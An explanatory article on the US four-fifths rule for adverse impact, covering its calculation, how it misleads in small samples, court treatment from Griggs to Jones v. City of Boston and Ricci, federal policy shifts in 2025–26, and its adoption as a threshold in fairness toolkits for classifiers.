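# The four-fifths rule as a test for group disparities in classifier outputs, and why it misleads in small samples

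## What the four-fifths rule says and how it is calculated

The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb from US employment law for comparing how often a hiring procedure selects members of different groups. A group's selection rate is the share of its members that the procedure selects. Under the rule, the procedure deserves a closer look if the lower rate divided by the higher is below 0.8. Four federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978 with written tests, interviews and application forms in mind. Developers and auditors now also apply it to trained models that score or sort people.

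The calculation needs a few counts and some division. The result does not show how many people each percentage is based on, so a ratio of 0.7 from twenty applicants looks the same as one from twenty thousand.

### The federal text

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, a 1978 federal document on when a hiring test or similar procedure counts as discriminatory. It appears at 29 CFR 1607.4(D), in the regulations of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination. The rule compares selection rates, the share of each group's members who receive the favourable outcome. If the rate for any race, sex or ethnic group is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies will generally regard that as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). Adverse impact means a substantially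 lower selection rate for one group, whatever the cause or intent. If the rate is above four-fifths, the agencies generally will not regard it as such evidence. The EEOC has moved to rescind its interpretive portions of the Guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026, according to the National Law Review.

The same paragraph of the regulation allows exceptions in both directions. A gap too small to violate the four-fifths rule may still amount to adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's conduct discouraged members of a group from applying. A gap large enough to violate the rule may not amount to adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has brought in an unusual pool of minority or female candidates. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, officials may look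 at results over a longer period, or at results from the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere. If an employer keeps no records and a group is under-represented in the job compared with the relevant labour market, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data.

The Guidelines treat a procedure with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, which normally means producing evidence that it predicts or reflects job performance. An employer whose procedure shows no adverse impact does not have to produce this evidence, so in practice the 0.8 threshold determines which employers must carry out expensive validation.

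### A worked example

In *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, computer scientist Manish Raghavan and law professor Pauline Kim imagine a procedure that selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants. With 100 applicants in each group, the counts form a two-by-two table.

| | Selected | Not selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
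| Black applicants | 67 | 33 | 67% |
| White applicants | 90 | 10 | 90% |

The EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, the agencies' 1979 commentary on the Guidelines, sets out the calculation in four steps.

1. Divide the number selected in each group by the number who applied: 67/100 = 67% and 90/100 = 90%.
2. Find the group with the highest rate. Here it is the white applicants, who become the reference group, the group whose rate goes in the denominator.
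3. Divide the other group's rate by the reference group's: 67/90 = 0.74. This is the impact ratio, also called the adverse impact ratio or, in software, the disparate impact ratio.
4. Compare the result with 0.8. Since 0.74 is lower, the rule indicates adverse impact against Black applicants.

If the procedure had selected 72 Black applicants instead of 67, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80. The regulation covers rates below and above four-fifths but not exactly four-fifths. The commentary settles that case with an example of four groups, in which the hiring rate is 60% for Whites, 51% for Black applicants, 48% for Hispanics and 45% for American Indians. Dividing the other three rates by the highest gives ratios of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, and the agencies find adverse impact only for American Indians.

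The commentary also specifies which groups and applicants to include. Employers compare men with women and racial groups with one another, but they need not compare combinations such as Black women and white men. Nor must they calculate the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the labour force or applicable workforce. People who withdraw their applications are not counted. The agencies look first at the whole selection process for a job, and in most circumstances they examine its separate stages only if the overall result shows adverse impact. A résumé-screening program is one such stage, so a low ratio there would not by itself have drawn the agencies' attention if the final hires showed no adverse impact.

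### Where the 80% figure came from

The 80% figure comes from California, where the state's Fair Employment Practice Commission appointed a committee of testing professionals in 1971 to update its guidelines on employee selection. The commission published the result in October 1972. The committee's definition of adverse effect required both a difference between the groups' rejection rates that was statistically significant at the 5% level and an acceptance rate for the protected group below 80% of the rate for everyone else. The 80% line therefore began as a safe harbour, because an employer at or above it did not meet the definition even if the difference in rejection rates was statistically significant.

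The federal agencies kept the four-fifths threshold but tied it less closely to the test. By the end of 1976 they had two different sets of guidelines, and the Carter administration pressed for a single position. The EEOC, the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice adopted the Uniform Guidelines on 25 August 1978. In the preamble, the EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* (1978), they called the rule "a practical device to keep the attention of enforcement agencies on serious discrepancies" and said it was not a legal definition of discrimination.

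Some employers and professionals had asked the agencies to make statistical significance the basic standard. Some civil rights groups objected that a four-fifths line would permit some unlawful discrimination. The agencies rejected both arguments. They answered that most employers fill too few positions in most jobs for significance tests to be the main tool, and that people make many everyday decisions without such tests. The 1979 commentary adds that unless the sample is large, even a large real difference between groups is likely to fail a significance test at the usual 5% level.

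A real difference can indeed fail a significance test in a small sample, because chance alone could easily have produced a gap of the same size. If a ratio replaces the test, chance still affects the result but is no longer measured. The agencies seem to have known this, since they wrote an exception for small numbers into the rule, though they didn't say how small is too small. Bobko and Roth (2004), in *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact*, say the rule is intuitively appealing and arithmetically simple, but find many ambiguities in how it is defined and used.

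### Scores, cut-offs and base rates

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each case to a category, such as "advance" or "reject". In the typical hiring use that Raghavan and Kim describe, an applicant supplies a résumé, answers to a questionnaire or a recorded video. Software breaks this material into data points, and a model trained on historical data turns them into a recommendation. Many classifiers first produce a numerical score. Someone then chooses a cut-off, and applicants who score above it are selected. If the cut-off is 70, a group's selection rate is the share of its members who score above 70. Moving the cut-off changes the selection rates without changing the model.

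The 1978 Uniform Guidelines, written with paper tests in mind, already warned that a cut-off score may have an adverse impact, in which case the employer has to justify it. They also stated that ranking applicants by score would usually have a greater adverse effect than using scores only to screen out the unqualified.

For a classifier with a yes-or-no output, the impact ratio is

Pr(yes | group 0) / Pr(yes | group 1),

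the probability of a favourable output for a member of one group divided by the same probability for a member of the other. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, point out that the version common in computer science puts the majority group in the denominator, where the federal rule puts the group with the highest rate. The two are often the same group. When they are not, the verdict can change. If a model selects 50% of the majority and 80% of a minority, the majority-based ratio is 1.6 and raises no flag, while the federal calculation gives 50/80, or 0.63, and indicates adverse impact against the majority.

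A group's selection rate is different from its base rate, which is the share of its members who truly have the property the classifier is meant to detect, such as being qualified for the job. (Usage varies, and Watkins and colleagues use "base rate" for the rate of favourable outcomes.) Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in one group are qualified and 45 of 100 in another. A classifier that made no mistakes would select exactly those people, and the rule would flag it because its impact ratio would be 45/60, or 0.75. Whether that flag is a mistake depends on why the base rates differ and on whether "qualified" fairly describes what the employer measured, and the ratio doesn't show either.

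### Chance

When two people each toss a fair coin ten times, both coins have the same underlying rate of heads, 50%, but the observed rates will usually differ. If one person gets six heads and the other gets four, the ratio is 0.67. The lower count falls below four-fifths of the higher in about 56% of such trials. With a thousand tosses each, this would happen less than once in a hundred thousand trials.

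The observed selection rate is the share of applicants whom the procedure selected. The underlying rate is the share it would select from an unlimited number of similar applicants. Even if a classifier always gives the same résumé the same score, chance still affects the observed rate through who happens to apply that month. The observed ratio accurately describes one batch of applicants, but reading it as a property of the classifier can mislead.

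This can lead to two kinds of error. A false flag is an observed impact ratio below 0.8 when the underlying selection rates are equal, as with the fair coins. A missed disparity is an observed ratio of 0.8 or more when the underlying ratio is below 0.8. If one of the coins came up heads only 30% of the time, the underlying ratio would be 0.6, but in more than a fifth of ten-toss trials the lower count of heads would still be at least four-fifths of the higher.

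The agencies' commentary includes an example similar to the coin example. An employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 Black applicants (15%), for a ratio of 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the Black rate would have been 20% and the white rate just under 19%. The EEOC advises against enforcement where one different hiring decision would reverse the gap, unless the lower rate persists long enough to form a pattern.

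The usual way to quantify this worry is a test of statistical significance, which calculates how likely a gap at least as large as the observed one would be if the underlying rates were equal. If that probability is below a threshold fixed in advance, commonly 5%, the result counts as statistically significant. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that both hire 30% of men and 20% of women, one with 100 applicants of each sex and the other with ten. The table adds a third, larger firm and the result of a chi-squared test, a standard method for such counts, though only a rough one for groups of ten.

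| Applicants of each sex | Men hired | Women hired | Impact ratio | How often equal underlying rates would give a gap this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | about 61% of the time |
| 100 | 30 | 20 | 0.67 | about 10% of the time |
| 1,000 | 300 | 200 | 0.67 | less than once in a million |

The ratio is the same in every row. Raghavan and Kim are right that the gap means more at the firm with 100 applicants of each sex than at the firm with ten, but even at the larger firm it is not statistically significant at the 5% level. The earlier example, with 67 and 90 selected out of 100, has a ratio closer to 1, at 0.74, but much stronger evidence of a disparity, because equal rates would produce such a gap less than one time in a thousand. But significance tests at the 5% level will also flag up to about one in twenty procedures whose underlying rates are equal, and a nonsignificant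 result does not prove that the rates are equal, especially in a small sample.

A difference has practical significance, as distinct from statistical significance, if it is large enough to matter, whatever the sample size. With 100,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 49% differ by far more than chance would explain, but the impact ratio is 0.98 and few people would call the gap serious. The four-fifths rule is a crude standard of practical significance, and the agencies did not always follow it. They gave the example of an employer that rejects anyone with an arrest record, which nationwide would disqualify 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic whites. The selection rates would be 90% and 96%, and their ratio of 0.94 is well above the 0.8 threshold. But Hispanic applicants would be two and a half times as likely to be rejected, and the agencies said they would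 treat the policy as having an adverse impact. The same decisions can look nearly equal or very unequal depending on whether the ratio compares selection rates or rejection rates.

### Kinds of evidence about the rule

A researcher must know the underlying rates to count false flags and missed disparities, but nobody knows them in real hiring. Mathematical analysis therefore assumes them. From two assumed rates and two group sizes, a researcher can calculate the probability that the observed ratio falls below 0.8. The analysis can also show how base rates and cut-off scores change the ratio when chance plays no part. The results apply to an actual applicant pool only to the extent that the assumptions match it. Simulation also starts from rates the researcher chooses, but a computer draws thousands of artificial applicant pools and counts the errors. Researchers can therefore study procedures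 that are too awkward for a formula, such as using the ratio and a significance test together.

Controlled tests submit made-up applications to a real system, changing only a name or another marker of group membership, and can show whether the marker itself alters the outcome. They don't give the impact ratio for real applicants, whose qualifications and numbers differ from those in the test. Observing deployed systems provides real impact ratios and group sizes, which show how often auditors apply the rule to groups small enough for chance to matter. But it can't show which flags are false, because the underlying rates can't be observed.

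## Agency documents and court decisions on the ratio

Whether an impact ratio falls above or below 0.8 does not by itself determine an employer's liability under federal law. Courts have treated the ratio as one piece of evidence at one stage of a case and have often given it little weight.

### The three steps of a disparate impact case

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law against job discrimination. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that Title VII can prohibit a neutral practice because of its effects, a doctrine called disparate impact. Duke Power had required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. The Court held them unlawful even though the lower courts had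 found no intent to discriminate. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion otherwise hostile to the doctrine, gives the steps of a disparate-impact case as follows.

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
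2. The employer may then show that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

The parties can use the ratio at step 1. The statute sets no minimum size for the disparity and does not mention four-fifths. A plaintiff can offer a ratio of 0.74 as evidence of an impact, and an employer can offer 0.95 as evidence against one, but the judge decides how much weight to give either figure. The Uniform Guidelines do not bind the judge either. Congress gave the EEOC no authority to make binding rules under Title VII, so courts follow the Guidelines only as far as they find them persuasive, as federal appeals judge Kayatta pointed out in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014).

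### Two or three standard deviations

In 1977, a year before the agencies adopted the four-fifths rule, the Supreme Court gave judges a different way to measure disparities, using standard deviations. If an employer ignores race when hiring, the expected number of Black hires follows from the share of Black people in the pool, and the standard deviation measures how far the actual number typically differs from it by chance. In *Castaneda v. Partida*, a case about jury selection, the Court remarked that a social scientist would doubt that a drawing was random if the gap exceeded "two or three standard deviations". A gap of 1.96 standard deviations corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Later that year, the Court applied the same standard to hiring in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*.

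Hazelwood, a suburban district near St. Louis, hired 405 teachers over two school years, of whom 15 were Black. In the area including the city, 15.4% of teachers were Black, which implies about 62 Black hires, more than six standard deviations above the actual number. Excluding the city, the figure was 5.7%, which implies about 23, less than two standard deviations above the actual number. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide which comparison was right. A significance test accounts for chance but does not determine which labor pool to use. *Hazelwood* concerned intentional discrimination, but courts later applied its standard-deviation measure to disparate impact cases.

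A threshold of "two or three" standard deviations is imprecise, and Judge Kayatta noted that any number greater than two or three is greater than two. Most federal courts have settled on 1.96.

The Supreme Court expressed doubts about the ratio in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), a case brought by a Black bank employee whose supervisors had passed her over for promotion. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for four justices, noted that critics had attacked the four-fifths rule on technical grounds and that it had served courts only as a rule of thumb. She did not replace it with a fixed test, and wrote that no particular number of standard deviations could decide whether a plaintiff had made out a case.

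Lower courts had already dealt with small samples. In *Fudge v. City of Providence Fire Department* (1985), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers much of New England, refused to let a plaintiff rely on the ratio where too few people had applied to rule out chance. The court called the rule "not an accurate test of discriminatory impact".

Not every court has treated statistical significance as enough to show disparate impact. In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, found no disparate impact in a difference that was statistically significant but limited in size. Judge Kayatta found that other circuits had issued few decisions on whether a disparity must also be large, and that those decisions disagreed.

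### The Boston hair tests

That question arose in *Jones v. City of Boston*, where the numbers were unusually clear. From 1999 to 2006, the Boston Police Department tested the hair of its officers and cadets every year for cocaine and other drugs. Those who tested positive lost their jobs unless they accepted rehabilitation and an unpaid suspension of 45 working days. Ten Black plaintiffs sued, denying that they had used cocaine and arguing that the test gave false positives on a type of hair common among Black people.

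| Officers and cadets, 1999–2006 | Tests | Positive for cocaine | Pass rate | Fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 4,222 | 55 | 98.7% | 1.3% |
| White | nearly 11,000 | 30 | 99.7% | 0.3% |

Dividing one pass rate by the other gives an impact ratio of 0.99, far above the 0.8 line. Dividing the fail rates shows that Black employees tested positive almost five times as often as white employees. The trial judge, George O'Toole, ruled for the department in 2012. He noted that the Black pass rate was at least 97% of the white rate and refused to consider failure rates, reasoning that the EEOC had written the rule about selection rather than exclusion, as Califano and Kappelman (2012) reported.

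The First Circuit reversed that ruling in 2014. If race had made no difference, about 24 of the 85 positive results would have come from Black employees, but 55 did. By the department's own calculation, the gap was 7.14 standard deviations, which chance alone would almost never produce. The department objected that many of the same people took the test year after year, so the results were not independent. The court did not decide whether this objection had merit because the department had not developed it. The 7.14 figure may therefore overstate the evidence.

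The yearly figures show how much the result depended on sample size. In 2005, 3 of 529 Black employees and 1 of 1,289 white employees tested positive. The Black rate was about seven times the white rate, but the difference was only 1.43 standard deviations. In 2003, the counts were 6 of 529 and 3 of 1,260, and the difference was just large enough to be statistically significant, at 2.01 standard deviations. The plaintiffs could show a significant difference in at least three of the eight individual years, but some of them had tested positive in other years and needed the pooled data to make their case.

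The four-fifths rule failed here because pass rates were high, not because the sample was small. The underlying ratio of pass rates was almost certainly close to 0.99 too, so the observed ratio was accurate. But if every group passes at a rate of 80% or more, the ratio cannot fall below 0.8, however unevenly the failures are distributed. Kayatta gave the example of an imaginary police force of about 500 Black and 1,200 white officers that fires 90 Black officers and no white ones. The rule does not flag this, because 82% of the Black officers keep their jobs, against 100% of the white officers. If the court counted firings as the "selections", the rule would flag this case, but it would also flag the firing of a single Black officer and nobody else. And if the same force gave a pay rise to 12 white officers (1%) and 3 Black officers (0.6%), the ratio of 0.6 would count as adverse impact,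 although the decision affected far fewer people and did them far less harm.

The department's better argument was that the law should ignore differences that are statistically significant but trivial. Kayatta accepted that the Uniform Guidelines can reasonably be read to require practical significance, and that a very small disparity is unlikely to conceal an intent to discriminate. He still rejected the requirement, because he knew of no generally accepted measure of practical significance and thought judges and juries would have to rely on intuition. He also expected other parts of the law to screen out most trivial disparities. Small disparities are hard to prove without large samples, which plaintiffs often lack, and an employer with a good reason for its practice can still win at step 2. He therefore concluded that a plaintiff who soundly shows statistical significance need not also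 show practical significance.

The First Circuit has refused to let either side win on the ratio alone. It rejected a plaintiff's reliance on a low ratio from a small sample in *Fudge* and an employer's reliance on a high ratio from a large sample in *Jones*.

The plaintiffs had won only step 1. In the second appeal of *Jones v. City of Boston*, Kayatta (2016) held that the hair test was job-related and consistent with business necessity. No party had disputed the accuracy of the negative results, which almost everyone tested received, and a test can serve an employer's needs without being perfect. But he found that a jury could decide step 3 for the plaintiffs, and the court sent the case back again, more than ten years after they first sued. The plaintiffs had proposed following each positive hair test with a series of random urine tests and disciplining only those who failed one of these.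 The department already trusted urine tests to monitor officers returning from rehabilitation. If the hair test did produce false positives more often for Black employees, the urine tests would clear some of those employees and shrink the disparity.

### New Haven's promotion exams

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven, Connecticut, lost a discrimination suit because it had acted on impact ratios well below 0.8. Its fire department had set exams for promotion. On the captain's exam, 16 of 25 white candidates passed (64%), as did 3 of 8 Black candidates and 3 of 8 Hispanic candidates (37.5% each), so the impact ratio was 0.59 for both minority groups. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit, and a group of firefighters, nearly all of them white, sued it for intentional discrimination.

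The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters. Everyone agreed that the pass rates satisfied step 1, which the Court described as a threshold showing of a significant statistical disparity "and nothing more". To discard results because of race, the city needed a strong basis in evidence for believing that it would lose a disparate impact case. That required evidence that the exams were not job-related or that the city had refused an equally good alternative, and the city had neither.

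Because the parties conceded step 1, the Court did not need to ask whether chance could explain the pass rates. Chance could explain the results of the captain's exam alone, since groups of 8 and 25 with equal underlying pass rates would produce a gap this large roughly one time in five. The evidence as a whole was stronger, because the lieutenant's exam had 77 candidates and even lower ratios. Kayatta later read the case narrowly, saying that the Court had cited the pass rates to support an undisputed point and had not approved using the ratio to override a proper statistical calculation.

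### Federal policy in 2025 and 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directed federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate impact liability. By June 2026 the EEOC had stopped pursuing such claims, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, quotes the order's aim of ending the use of this liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order objected that the doctrine creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination wherever outcomes differ between groups, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*. The four-fifths rule is narrower than such a presumption because it generally lets smaller gaps pass.

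In February 2026, EEOC chair Andrea Lucas asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions were constitutional as her agency interpreted them. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, answered on 9 June that they were not. In its view, the Constitution permits disparate impact liability only to uncover practices that likely reflect intentional discrimination, whereas the EEOC had allowed liability for unequal effects alone, which pressured employers to make decisions based on race. The Office relied heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision that narrowed the Voting Rights Act in a similar way.

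The opinion corrects each of the three steps. At step 1 the plaintiff must show, from the first court filing onwards, that the specific practice caused the disparity, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices. At step 2 the employer need only show that the practice is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar practices are presumed to be job-related, and only a practice with no plausible connection to the job can create liability. At step 3 the plaintiff must prove that an alternative would have less disparate impact and work just as well, taking its cost into account. On this reading, an employer could defend even a practice with an impact ratio of 0.5 by pointing to a plausible link between the practice and the job.

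The opinion criticizes what the Uniform Guidelines require of an employer once there is adverse impact, but does not discuss the 0.8 threshold. Its main target is the validation study, for which the Office counted between 19 and 34 "essential" documentation items, depending on the type of study. The Office also dismissed the exemption for employers whose procedures have no adverse impact. An employer often cannot know whether it qualifies until it has sorted its results by race, and the Office regarded that sorting as part of the harm.

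A group of former EEOC leaders, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, replied on 1 July. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, summarises their arguments. They pointed out that since 1964 Title VII has also banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities, whatever the employer's motive. The Supreme Court, they said, has applied both parts of the law for decades without finding a conflict with the Constitution, and the Justice Department had relied on a concurrence by Justice Antonin Scalia in *Ricci* that no other justice joined. They argued that presuming hiring tests to be job-related contradicts the statute, which makes the employer prove it, and that *Callais* concerned the deliberate use of race in drawing electoral districts, which is very different from a neutral hiring test. They added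 that disparate impact law is one of the few safeguards on automated hiring, and that the opinion seemed designed to let employers use AI screening tools without checking them against the needs of the job.

The former officials have the stronger position on the statutory text, at least at step 2, where Congress explicitly put the burden of proof on the employer. The constitutional question is more open, because the Court in *Ricci* expressly declined to answer it. An Office of Legal Counsel opinion does not bind the courts on either question.

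The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, issued an interim rule that removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations. The rule took effect on 31 July 2026, according to the law firm NT Lakis. In its announcement, OPM called the Guidelines unlawful but kept the requirement that federal hiring procedures be job-related, professionally developed and based on sound job analysis. It invited public comments for 60 days before deciding whether to revise, withdraw or finalise the rule.

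The EEOC's text matters more to private employers, and the agency is withdrawing it in two parts. The interpretive part, which includes the four-fifths rule, was at the final stage in July and was planned to take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The rules on keeping records by race, sex and ethnicity were only at the proposal stage, and the agency must allow public comment before it can withdraw them. The rescission went to the White House for review in October 2026, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. No report of a final rule had appeared by early December. The case the Supreme Court accepted on 19 October 2026 concerns school admissions, not Title VII, so it will not directly settle the dispute over hiring tests.

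None of this changes the three steps in Title VII, and private plaintiffs can still sue under them. Employers would lose the official method for validating a test, which courts had long accepted as a way to prove business necessity. According to the National Law Review, judges may still find that method persuasive after the Guidelines are gone. Judges could also continue to find the ratio persuasive, which they were free to disregard even while the Guidelines were in force.

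State and local governments have their own disparate impact standards, and some have extended them to automated hiring. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, bars employers from using AI in hiring in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. New York City requires bias audits that report impact ratios. An employer that operates in several states therefore has reason to keep calculating the ratio whatever the EEOC does.

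### A cheap screen or a pressure towards racial balance

The argument for the ratio is that it requires little data and no proof of intent. Intent is hard to prove, and a hiring test can exclude capable people for years without anyone intending it. The requirements in *Griggs* looked neutral but had little to do with the work. An employer or agency with only a list of applicants and outcomes can calculate an impact ratio in minutes and see where to look more closely. Even Kayatta, after listing the rule's defects, thought it could help agencies decide which cases to pursue and help employers that did not want to commission a fuller statistical analysis. The ratio is arguably more useful for checking software than for checking human decisions, because a trained model has no motive to uncover and a vendor may sell the same model to hundreds of employers.

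The objection to the ratio is that employers will adjust their selections to meet whatever number the government monitors. For the employer in the earlier example, who selected 67 of 100 Black applicants and 90 of 100 white applicants, a validation study would be slow and expensive. Selecting five more Black applicants would immediately raise the ratio to four-fifths without improving the test. The Office of Legal Counsel argued that this temptation is always present because nearly every hiring process has a disparate impact on some group. It also argued that the government may not push employers to discriminate by race, since it may not do so itself. The Supreme Court expressed a milder form of this concern in *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case. It upheld disparate impact liability but warned that liability based solely on a statistical disparity could lead defendants to adopt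 racial quotas.

This objection is stronger when the ratio is used in small samples, because an employer can fall below 0.8 by chance. If it changes its decisions in response, it treats people differently by race to correct a disparity that did not exist. However, Title VII expressly does not require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance, and *Ricci* made it risky for an employer to discard a test because of its racial results. The former EEOC leaders also objected that the Justice Department had identified no evidence that employers respond in the way it fears. Both sides have made legal arguments that depend on how employers behave, without enough data to settle that question.

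Legal texts cannot show how often the four-fifths rule errs. A judge sees only one employer's figures, and the cases that reach judgment are not a representative sample of all the procedures the rule could apply to. The Boston data show that a test can pass the rule despite a difference that chance can hardly explain, but not how many other tests do the same or how many employers have fallen below 0.8 by chance alone.

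## How research papers and software made the rule a classifier metric

Courts came to treat the impact ratio as one piece of evidence, often a weak one. Computer scientists wanted something a program could calculate from a dataset, so they turned the ratio into a definition of disparate impact. Several software packages for checking classifiers for bias now offer 0.8 as the threshold for fairness, usually without the exceptions that the federal agencies wrote into the rule.

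### A definition and a bound

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, wanted to check an algorithm for bias without seeing its code, which a company may keep secret. They worked from a dataset with three parts: a protected attribute such as sex, each person's other attributes, and a yes-or-no outcome such as "will hire". By their definition, the dataset has disparate impact if

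Pr(yes | minority group) / Pr(yes | majority group) ≤ 0.8.

"Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact" (Feldman et al., 2015) acknowledges that its definition is a simplification. It notes that the Supreme Court had resisted a "rigid mathematical formula" and that business necessity can excuse a disparate impact in hiring. A footnote adds that the definition uses only the data at hand and ignores statistical significance.

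The definition let them connect the ratio to prediction. If a procedure selects two groups at very different rates, its outcomes help predict who belongs to which group. Feldman and colleagues measured this with the balanced error rate, which is the average of the error rates in the two groups when someone guesses each person's group. Blind guessing scores 50%. Suppose the guesser sees only the outcomes and assigns everyone selected to the group with the higher selection rate and everyone rejected to the other group. Call the lower selection rate b and the higher one h.

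1. The guess is wrong for a share b of the lower-rate group (those selected) and a share 1 − h of the higher-rate group (those rejected).
2. The balanced error is therefore (b + 1 − h)/2.
3. If the impact ratio is 0.8 or less, h is at least 1.25b, so the balanced error is at most (b + 1 − 1.25b)/2 = 1/2 − b/8.

For the procedure that selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants, the bound is 41.6% and the actual balanced error is 38.5%.

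Conversely, if a program can predict group membership from people's other attributes with a balanced error that low, then a classifier could use the same attributes to produce a disparate impact by selecting everyone the program assigns to the majority. If no program can, then no classifier limited to those attributes can have a ratio of 0.8 or less on that data while selecting a share b of the minority. Feldman and colleagues proposed to certify datasets on this basis, and to repair those that failed by altering the attributes until nobody could predict the group from them.

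The bound is weak when selection is rare. At b = 2% it is 49.75%, barely different from blind guessing, and Feldman and colleagues pointed out that an employer could exploit this. A gap between selection rates of 2% and 2.5% also takes a lot of data to detect, since each group would need nearly 7,000 people before the gap reached 1.96 standard deviations.

In small datasets the bound has the opposite problem, because it can flag differences that would often arise by chance. If an employer hires three of ten men and two of ten women, guessing sex from the outcome gives a balanced error of 45%, which is under the bound of 47.5%. Yet if the underlying rate were 25% for both sexes, the numbers hired would differ by at least one about 79% of the time. (The chi-squared test's figure of 61% is only a rough approximation for groups this small.) Feldman and colleagues suggested using a range of values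 when the selection rate or the error is uncertain, which would give a range of ratios, but the definition itself compares a single ratio with 0.8.

### What the toolkits recommend

In February 2022, Watkins and colleagues surveyed seven fairness toolkits, software packages that calculate measures such as the impact ratio for a trained model. They could find download counts only for the four open-source packages.

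| Toolkit | Downloads | Name for the ratio | Suggested an 80% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn (Microsoft) | 391,898 | Selection rate ratio | No |
| AI Fairness 360 (IBM) | 178,736 | Disparate impact ratio | Yes |
| Aequitas | 83,750 | Impact parity | Yes, and for other measures too |
| Audit-AI (pymetrics) | 21,159 | 4/5 test | Yes |
| Salesforce Einstein | – | Disparate impact | Yes |
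| Fairplay Mortgage Fairness Monitor | – | Adverse impact ratio | Yes |
| H2O.ai | – | Adverse impact ratio | Yes |

Watkins and colleagues worried about how many improper legal claims might follow from more than 600,000 downloads. However, 58% of those downloads were of Fairlearn, the only toolkit that suggested no threshold. A download also doesn't show that anyone calculated the ratio or relied on it.

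The survey is better evidence of what developers were reading. The makers of Audit-AI described 0.80 as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC", although it has never been a legal requirement. An IBM tutorial applied the threshold to data on medical spending. Fairplay's product was for mortgage lenders, although US fair-lending regulations do not mention four-fifths in connection with disparate impact. Omitting the threshold from a toolkit did not always stop people from using it. Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who saw no threshold in Fairlearn, looked in AI Fairness 360 instead, and used 80%.

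Some developers have also applied the threshold to quantities other than selection rates. *Understanding Output*, a guide to the Aequitas toolkit's reports, counts any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair, including ratios of false positive rates. A classifier's false positive rate is the share of people without a property whom it wrongly labels as having it. This standard can give odd results. False positive rates of 1% and 2% are unfair under it, because one is double the other, while rates of 40% and 49% are fair.

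Wiśniewski and Biecek (2021) made 0.8 the default cutoff for five measures in *fairmodels*, a package for the statistical language R: selection rates, overall accuracy and three kinds of error or success rate. They acknowledged that the federal text has caveats about sample size but called the rule a good guideline, and they let users change the number. In their worked example, a model that rates people as good or bad credit risks passes on four measures. It fails on the fifth because its false positive rate is lower for women than for men, meaning that women who were bad risks got a good rating less often than men who were bad risks.

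In *Statistical Inference for Individual Fairness*, Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021) applied the four-fifths rule to a model's loss, a measure of how wrong its prediction is. Their test compares the loss on a real person with the loss on a similar, artificial person who may differ in attributes such as sex or race. They allowed the loss to rise on average to at most five-fourths of the original, citing the rule. Unlike most users of the threshold, they built a significance test around it. But the rule is about hiring rates, so it doesn't show that a 25% increase in loss is tolerable.

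Even for hiring, nobody seems to have derived the 80% figure from data. Watkins and colleagues found no official justification for it, only an account of the California committee's meetings in which 80% was a compromise between those who wanted 70% and those who wanted 90%. H2O.ai's researchers, whom the survey quotes, conceded that the threshold's relevance to measures other than the impact ratio was unclear.

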